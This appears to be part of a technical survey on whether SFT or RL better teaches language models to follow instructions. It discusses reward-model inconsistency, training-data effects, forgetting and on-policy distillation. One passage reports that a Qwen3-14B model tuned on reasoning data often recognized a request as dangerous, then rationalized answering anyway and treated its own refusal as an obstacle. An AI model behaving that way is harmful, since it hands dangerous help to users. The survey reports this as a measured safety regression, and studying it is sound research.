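### A scorer that misses the difference

A program that counts commas does so correctly whatever the rest of the prompt says. Judges and reward models, which have to assess everything else, can make the mistake that critics attribute to instruction tuning. Developers usually train a reward model $R$ on pairs of responses to the same instruction, with the loss

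$$L = -\log\sigma\left(R(I, y^+) - R(I, y^-)\right)$$

The instruction $I$ is the same in both terms. If people usually preferred the better-written response, the reward model could get a low loss by scoring the writing and ignoring the instruction. The data would contain too little mutual information to prevent this, as when film reviews always come with the same request.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested whether reward models distinguish between paired instructions that are similar but have different right answers. For example, one question asks for the primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive ones (red, green and blue). In one test, the reward model scored both answers from a pair against one of the questions. In the other, it scored one answer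 against both questions.

| Scorer | Picks the right answer (%) | Picks the right instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Reward models based on LLaMA 7B | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 |

The reward models did little better than guessing. In three of the four datasets (translation, summarization and paraphrase), the task stays the same and only the source text changes. Even on these, the reward models often failed to match a response to its source. They were right 47.7% of the time for summaries. A reward model that can't match a summary to its article is unlikely to detect that the requested length has changed from three sentences to one.

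Shen and colleagues tried replacing words in the training responses with synonyms and averaging each score with those of similar training examples. Together, these remedies raised the two results only to 57.3% and 54.1%. Neither adds pairs in which a good answer to one instruction is the wrong answer to another, and adding such pairs accounted for most of IOPO's improvement. Still, RL with a more consistent reward model produced more useful answers, so errors in the reward model do affect the model it trains.

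These were small reward models from 2023. Newer scorers are better but still far from reliable. Before choosing VerIF's design, Peng and colleagues tested scorers on pairs of responses in which one broke a constraint. (This test is also called IFBench but is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark.) QwQ-32B identified the better response in 37.4% of cases on its own and in 58.1% when combined with code checks. Scores can fall below 50% because a scorer can rate both responses the same. The judge in LIFT, a 2026 model, had an F1 score of 0.73 against human verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

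These errors limit what a mixed reward can fix. A page of repeated keywords is bad writing for any request, so even a reward model that ignores the instruction should give it a low score. But a fluent answer to a slightly different question would still get the bonus.

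## Is the loss at fault, or the data it is given?

Moving from SFT to RL changes both how training scores answers and where the answers come from, so either change could explain a result in RL's favor. In Sokoban, Lin and colleagues fixed the failure by varying the names of the moves, without changing the loss. Other researchers have also kept the next-token loss and changed the text, on a larger scale and with more mixed results.

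### The same questions with different answers

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, by Ren, Wang and colleagues, describes base models tuned on about 20,000 math problems with the ordinary loss. In the main dataset, a larger model (Qwen3-32B) reasoned at length before answering, and a program kept only responses with the right final answer. A second version dropped the reasoning and kept the worked solution that followed it. A third paired the same problems with human-written solutions, which were usually short and sometimes missed steps. A fourth had long reasoning about Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, instead of math problems. The IFEval scores, as the percentage of individual constraints met, were:

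| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| Verified reasoning | 68.9 | 56.6 | 46.9 |
| The same without the reasoning | 71.7 | 63.7 | 52.6 |
| Human-written solutions | 52.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| Countdown reasoning | 61.3 | 52.3 | 39.6 |

Depending on which answers to the same problems it was trained on, Qwen3-14B's score varied by 19 points, from well below the base model's score to well above it. If a model follows instructions worse after SFT, the cause may therefore be poor examples rather than the loss.

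Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, but the human-written solutions also differ in style and length. Qwen3-32B comes from the same family as two of the three models, so its wording is probably closer to what those two would generate.

These gains also aren't evidence that the loss taught the models to obey constraints. Every math prompt ended with the same request to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so a model could ignore that request without increasing its loss. The improvement looks more like the effect of response tuning, in which examples of good answers bring out an ability from pretraining.

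Verified reasoning didn't help every model. It lowered InternLM's score by 4 points, Granite-4.1-8B's from 55.2 to 42.3, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 35.0 to 33.7. Ren and colleagues argue that stronger models learn useful procedures from the reasoning, such as checking a result, while weaker ones mostly copy its length. The subject of the examples also had an effect, since reasoning about code brought Qwen3-14B to 73.7.

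They also trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. The GRPO model scored 65.9 or 69.7 on IFEval, depending on how the reward treated the answer's format, and the SFT model scored 68.9. Neither method seems clearly better on IFEval, although they used different amounts of computation and the SFT examples came from a larger model.

### Scores that fall before they recover

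When a developer measures the model also matters. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the verified reasoning three times with different random seeds and tested it along the way. One pass over the data takes 80 steps:

| Training steps | IFEval (%) | Average response length on IFEval (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 40 | 45.4 | 14,000 |
| 80 | 58.2 | 8,900 |
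| 320 | 65.9 | 4,200 |
| 640 | 68.4 | 3,800 |

Instruction-following scores dipped after one pass of SFT on math but recovered with further passes, so a researcher who stopped after the first pass would conclude that the training had damaged instruction following. Coding and science scores followed the same pattern.

The response lengths suggest that much of the dip came from the token limit. The models could write at most 32,768 tokens and averaged 28,300, so many probably reached the limit while still reasoning. The IFEval scorer removes the reasoning and checks what follows it, so a model that is cut off before its answer fails even if that answer would have followed the instructions.

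More training doesn't always help. In the card game that Jin and colleagues studied, the training rule stayed the same throughout, and accuracy under a new rule first rose and then fell. Ren and colleagues found that training for sixteen passes at twice the learning rate, without the usual gradual reduction in that rate, lowered scores broadly.

The recovery also came with a loss of safety. Qwen3-14B gave fully harmful answers to 20.0% of 300 harmful requests before training, 53.7% after training on verified reasoning, and 23.3% after training on the same data without the reasoning. In many of the harmful cases, the model first noted the danger, then found a reason to answer anyway, such as deciding that the request was educational. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. IFEval can't detect this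 change because its requests are harmless.

### Giving SFT as many samples as RL

Comparisons of SFT and RL often use the same questions for both methods but different numbers of answers. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 math problems. For RL, the model wrote eight answers to each problem. For SFT, it was first given one correct answer per solvable problem, which came to about 15,600 examples when Qwen3-14B wrote the answers. They measured general reasoning on twelve tests outside mathematics, such as planning, science questions and booking a flight under several conditions.

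With one answer per problem, the best SFT model averaged 40.1, against 43.8 for RL and 33.8 for the base model. Hou and colleagues then raised the number of SFT examples to about 138,000, to match every answer the model had written during RL. The averages, with standard errors that reflect only the choice of test questions, were:

| Training | Average on twelve tests |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 ± 0.41 |
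| RL | 43.8 ± 0.43 |
| SFT, all answers from the RL-trained model | 43.7 ± 0.41 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 ± 0.42 |
| SFT, all answers from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 ± 0.43 |

They conclude that SFT with a suitable mixture generalizes better than RL. But its 0.6-point lead is about one standard error of the difference, and they chose the mixture from several by its score on these same tests, so it's safer to call the result a tie. On Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5, and the best share of outside data was 50% instead of 10%.

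The tie also depended on RL, because the answers used for SFT came mostly from a model that had already gone through RL on the same problems. With the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B, SFT gained only 2.9 points over the base model, while RL gained 10. Training with the next-token loss could transfer RL's gains to another model, but this doesn't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

About 71% of the 138,000 examples ended in a wrong answer, yet adding them raised the scores. Hou and colleagues had two other models grade the steps in a sample of these answers, and the models rated the steps mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with correct ones didn't help (43.4 against 43.7). So "good data" can't simply mean data with correct final answers.

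The two teams also disagree about repetition. Hou and colleagues found that training on many different answers worked better than making several passes over fewer. Ren and colleagues found that, for the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000, including on IFEval (63.4 against 59.8). Their reasoning examples could be as long as 16,000 tokens and may have been harder to learn in one pass.

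Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger datasets to their variety. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, such as symmetry or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods. Larger datasets included more of the rare ones. The researchers also prove, for a very simplified model, that SFT learns common methods well and rare ones poorly, while RL learns all correct methods equally. The loss therefore matters in this model, although more data can make up for the difference. In the proof, RL gets credit for every correct method, even those the model is unlikely to use, whereas real RL learns only from the answers the model writes.

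### Scores below guessing

Some of the SFT models' results on individual tests are hard to believe. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has up to ten options per question, so guessing should give about 10%. With one answer per problem, the SFT model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%.

Random guessing would score higher than this. If the answers that the scoring program could read were at least as accurate as guesses, it could read no more than about 11% of the model's answers. The model may have stated its choice in a form that the program didn't recognize, or reached the length limit before stating one. Hou and colleagues don't report checking for either problem. Their score for the untuned model also suggests that the program couldn't read some answers. They report 9.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, while Ren and colleagues got 34.8% from the same model with a different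 prompt and scoring procedure.

The effect on the comparison is large. The next table recalculates the averages for one answer per problem without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, on which the SFT models also did badly:

| Training | MMLU-Pro | All twelve tests | The other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 1.1 | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 19.4 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
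| SFT, 70% RL-trained and 30% Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RL | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 |

On the other ten tests, the best SFT model is within 0.3 points of RL even with one answer per problem. So most of the gap that extra data seemed to close was in two tests where format may have decided the score. The larger datasets may have mainly taught the models to finish with a readable answer.

If format is the explanation, leaving these tests out makes the comparison of reasoning fairer but hides a difference in instruction following. The RL math prompts required a boxed answer. A model that keeps boxing its answers when a test prompt requires another form makes the same kind of mistake as the Sokoban models that kept outputting "Up". RL used the same problems, yet raised the scores on both tests. To find out whether format is the explanation, someone would have to read the SFT models' answers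 and count how many contain the right choice in the wrong form.

### Several instructions for one input

Neither of these projects designed its data to make the instruction matter. MUFFIN did, by pairing each input with an average of 46 instructions. Lou and colleagues, who include all three authors of the survey that stated the complaint about next-token training, tuned T5 models on it with the ordinary loss. They compared it with eight other datasets, seven of which also came from language models, and with Super-NaturalInstructions, a human-written collection that gives each task one instruction and many inputs. The average scores on four benchmarks were:

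| Training data | T5, 3 billion parameters | T5, 11 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct (best of the eight) | 32.7 | 36.6 |
| MUFFIN | 37.1 | 44.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 40.0 | 48.6 |

Volunteers also accepted 41.8% of the MUFFIN model's answers, compared with 34.4% of the Self-Instruct model's. They were told to be strict about explicit requirements such as length limits, so their acceptance rate is closer to a measure of instruction following than most benchmark scores are.

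The human-written collection still did better on average, even though a model could often guess its instructions from the inputs. One of the four benchmarks comes from that collection, which gives it an advantage there. The collection's examples are probably also cleaner than MUFFIN's, which have defects. Making sure the model needs the instruction doesn't make up for every other weakness in a dataset.

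The most informative result, though smaller, comes from an experiment in which Lou and colleagues kept the number of examples at 11,500 and added the parts of their method one at a time. The largest gain, from 37.5 to 41.2, came from adding multiple-choice questions whose options were labelled with random letters, numbers or symbols, much like the varied names in Sokoban. But this step also added classification examples, which were in the test but had been missing from the dataset, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

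A cleaner experiment would keep the inputs and responses the same and vary only the number of instructions per input. It would then test the models on one input with two conflicting instructions, which none of the four benchmarks does. Lou and colleagues didn't regard data as the whole answer. Their conclusion suggests that a dataset like MUFFIN makes possible a new objective that has the model compare instructions, as IOPO later did.

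### Instructions from the start of training

If most of the ability to follow instructions comes from pretraining, developers could change the pretraining data instead. *Instruction Pre-Training* (Cheng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) added generated instruction-response pairs to each page of ordinary pretraining text. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) replaced the pages with such pairs.

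About 18 million questions and requests, mostly from search engines, forums and chatbot logs, were turned into templates with blanks. One program matches each web page to suitable templates. A small language model fills in the blanks and builds an answer, at least 80% of it copied from the page, and another model removes poor pairs of requests and answers. For example, a page about two programming languages might produce a request to compare them and an answer drawn from the page. The procedure made about 1.08 billion pairs from a large web collection, using 4.3 million templates.

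Patel and colleagues then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 300 billion tokens:

| Pretraining text | MixEval (%) | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | FineInstructions' win rate against it on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | 24.0 | 3.5 | 63.6 |
| Pages rephrased by a model | 22.8 | 3.6 | 65.1 |
| Pages followed by questions and answers | 27.1 | 3.4 | 76.1 |
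| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 3.9 | – |

The paper describes this as changing the learning objective, but the model still learns to predict tokens, just from different text. The comparison with original web pages also gives the method an advantage, because the model trained on those pages was never trained on the request-and-answer format. A developer would normally tune that model on instructions before using it, and the main experiment doesn't include that step. The comparison with the other synthetic datasets is fairer, and FineInstructions performs better there too.

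None of these tests checks precise constraints, and two of the paper's observations are reasons for caution. Complex templates were difficult to match and fill in, so the data are probably weakest for requests with many requirements. The finished models also consistently wrote long answers and gave low probability to short ones, including the options in multiple-choice questions, so they evidently learned a habitual form of answer despite the millions of different templates.

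### Closeness to the model's own text

In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the outside answers helped much less than answers from a model related to the one being trained. Research on forgetting offers an explanation and helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the text's source.

Take RL in its simplest form, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $s$ is the model's success rate on a prompt $q$, the gradient that raises the expected reward is

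$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\right]=s\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\;\middle|\;r(y)=1\right]$$

The expression on the right is an ordinary SFT update on the model's own correct answers, multiplied by $s$. In this case the two methods differ mainly in who wrote the text and in whether the model writes new answers after every update. (GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, which SFT on correct answers doesn't do directly.)

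The source of the data matters because a task often has many correct solutions, some much closer than others to what the model already does. Suppose a request rules out a greeting, and the original model starts its letter with "Dear" with probability 0.6, "I" with 0.3 and "Thank" with 0.1. Two trained models always obey the request, but one splits its letters 75–25 between "I" and "Thank", while the other always starts with "Thank". The first has a KL divergence from the original model of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, and the second has one of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. RL tends to stay closer to the original model because it reinforces correct openings the model already writes. SFT on a dataset in which every such letter starts with "Thank" leads to the second model.

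In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that the distance between the tuned and original models determines how much the model forgets. They measured this distance as the KL divergence on the new task, and it predicted how much worse the model became at other things. On a small image task, SFT and RL fell on the same curve. Lambert gives the fit as R² = 0.96 and finds it surprising that measurements on the new task alone predict forgetting on old ones.

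*RL's Razor* also tested SFT on labels built to solve the task with the smallest possible divergence. This kept more of the old abilities than RL did at the same accuracy. SFT on the output of an RL-trained model matched RL. The paper concludes that the algorithm matters only through its effect on the distribution the model learns.

The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is looser in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that GRPO changed models less and caused less forgetting than SFT, and that SFT caused less forgetting than usual when it used text produced during RL. But across the paper's models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

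This account would help explain why RL preserved the ability to use new commands in Chu and colleagues' navigation task. However, when Lin and colleagues penalized changes to the parameters, they only partly restored this kind of ability.

### Getting such text without a full RL run

The best training text in these experiments came from a model that had already been through RL, so using that text still depends on RL. There are other ways to get text close to what the model itself would write.

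One is to rewrite an existing dataset. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization*, trained a copy of the model to rephrase worked math solutions. The copy earned a high reward if the rewritten solution reached the right answer and contained few tokens that the original model found very unlikely. They then tuned the model on the rewritten solutions with the ordinary loss. Qwen3-0.6B's average accuracy, mostly on logic and programming tests, was:

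| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on the original solutions | 46.1 |
| GRPO | 56.0 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions (STaR) | 56.5 |
| SFT on the rewritten solutions | 58.4 |

Training on the original solutions lowered the model's score by almost ten points, while training on rewritten versions raised it. The method also filtered out wrong and overlong solutions, so the new wording may not account for the whole difference. It still used RL to train the copy of the model that did the rewriting. STaR needs only a program that checks answers, and it did about as well as GRPO here. All of these results come from very small models, though, and the tests measure reasoning rather than instruction following.

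On-policy distillation takes another route. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, gives its own probabilities for each next token along the way. Training then lowers

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher. Suppose the student gives "Dear" and "I" a probability of 0.5 each after a request for no greeting, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The penalty at that position is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), or 1.61 nats. Like RL, the method trains on the student's own text, but it gives feedback on every token and still works when none of the student's answers is correct. A harmless alternative costs little if the teacher also finds it likely, which removes one of the main objections to having a single reference response.

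Hou and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as an SFT-style alternative that causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT and needs fewer samples and less computation than RL. They add that in newer self-distillation methods, the same model is both teacher and student. For this to work, the teacher copy needs an advantage, such as a worked solution in its prompt that the student doesn't get.

Training on the model's own text helps preserve its ability to follow instructions, but it doesn't require the model to use the instructions. If the Sokoban prompts always call the moves Up, Down, Left and Right, the model's own correct answers will use those words too, and a teacher will rate them highly. The model may forget more slowly how to use other names, but it can succeed in training without reading the names in the prompt.
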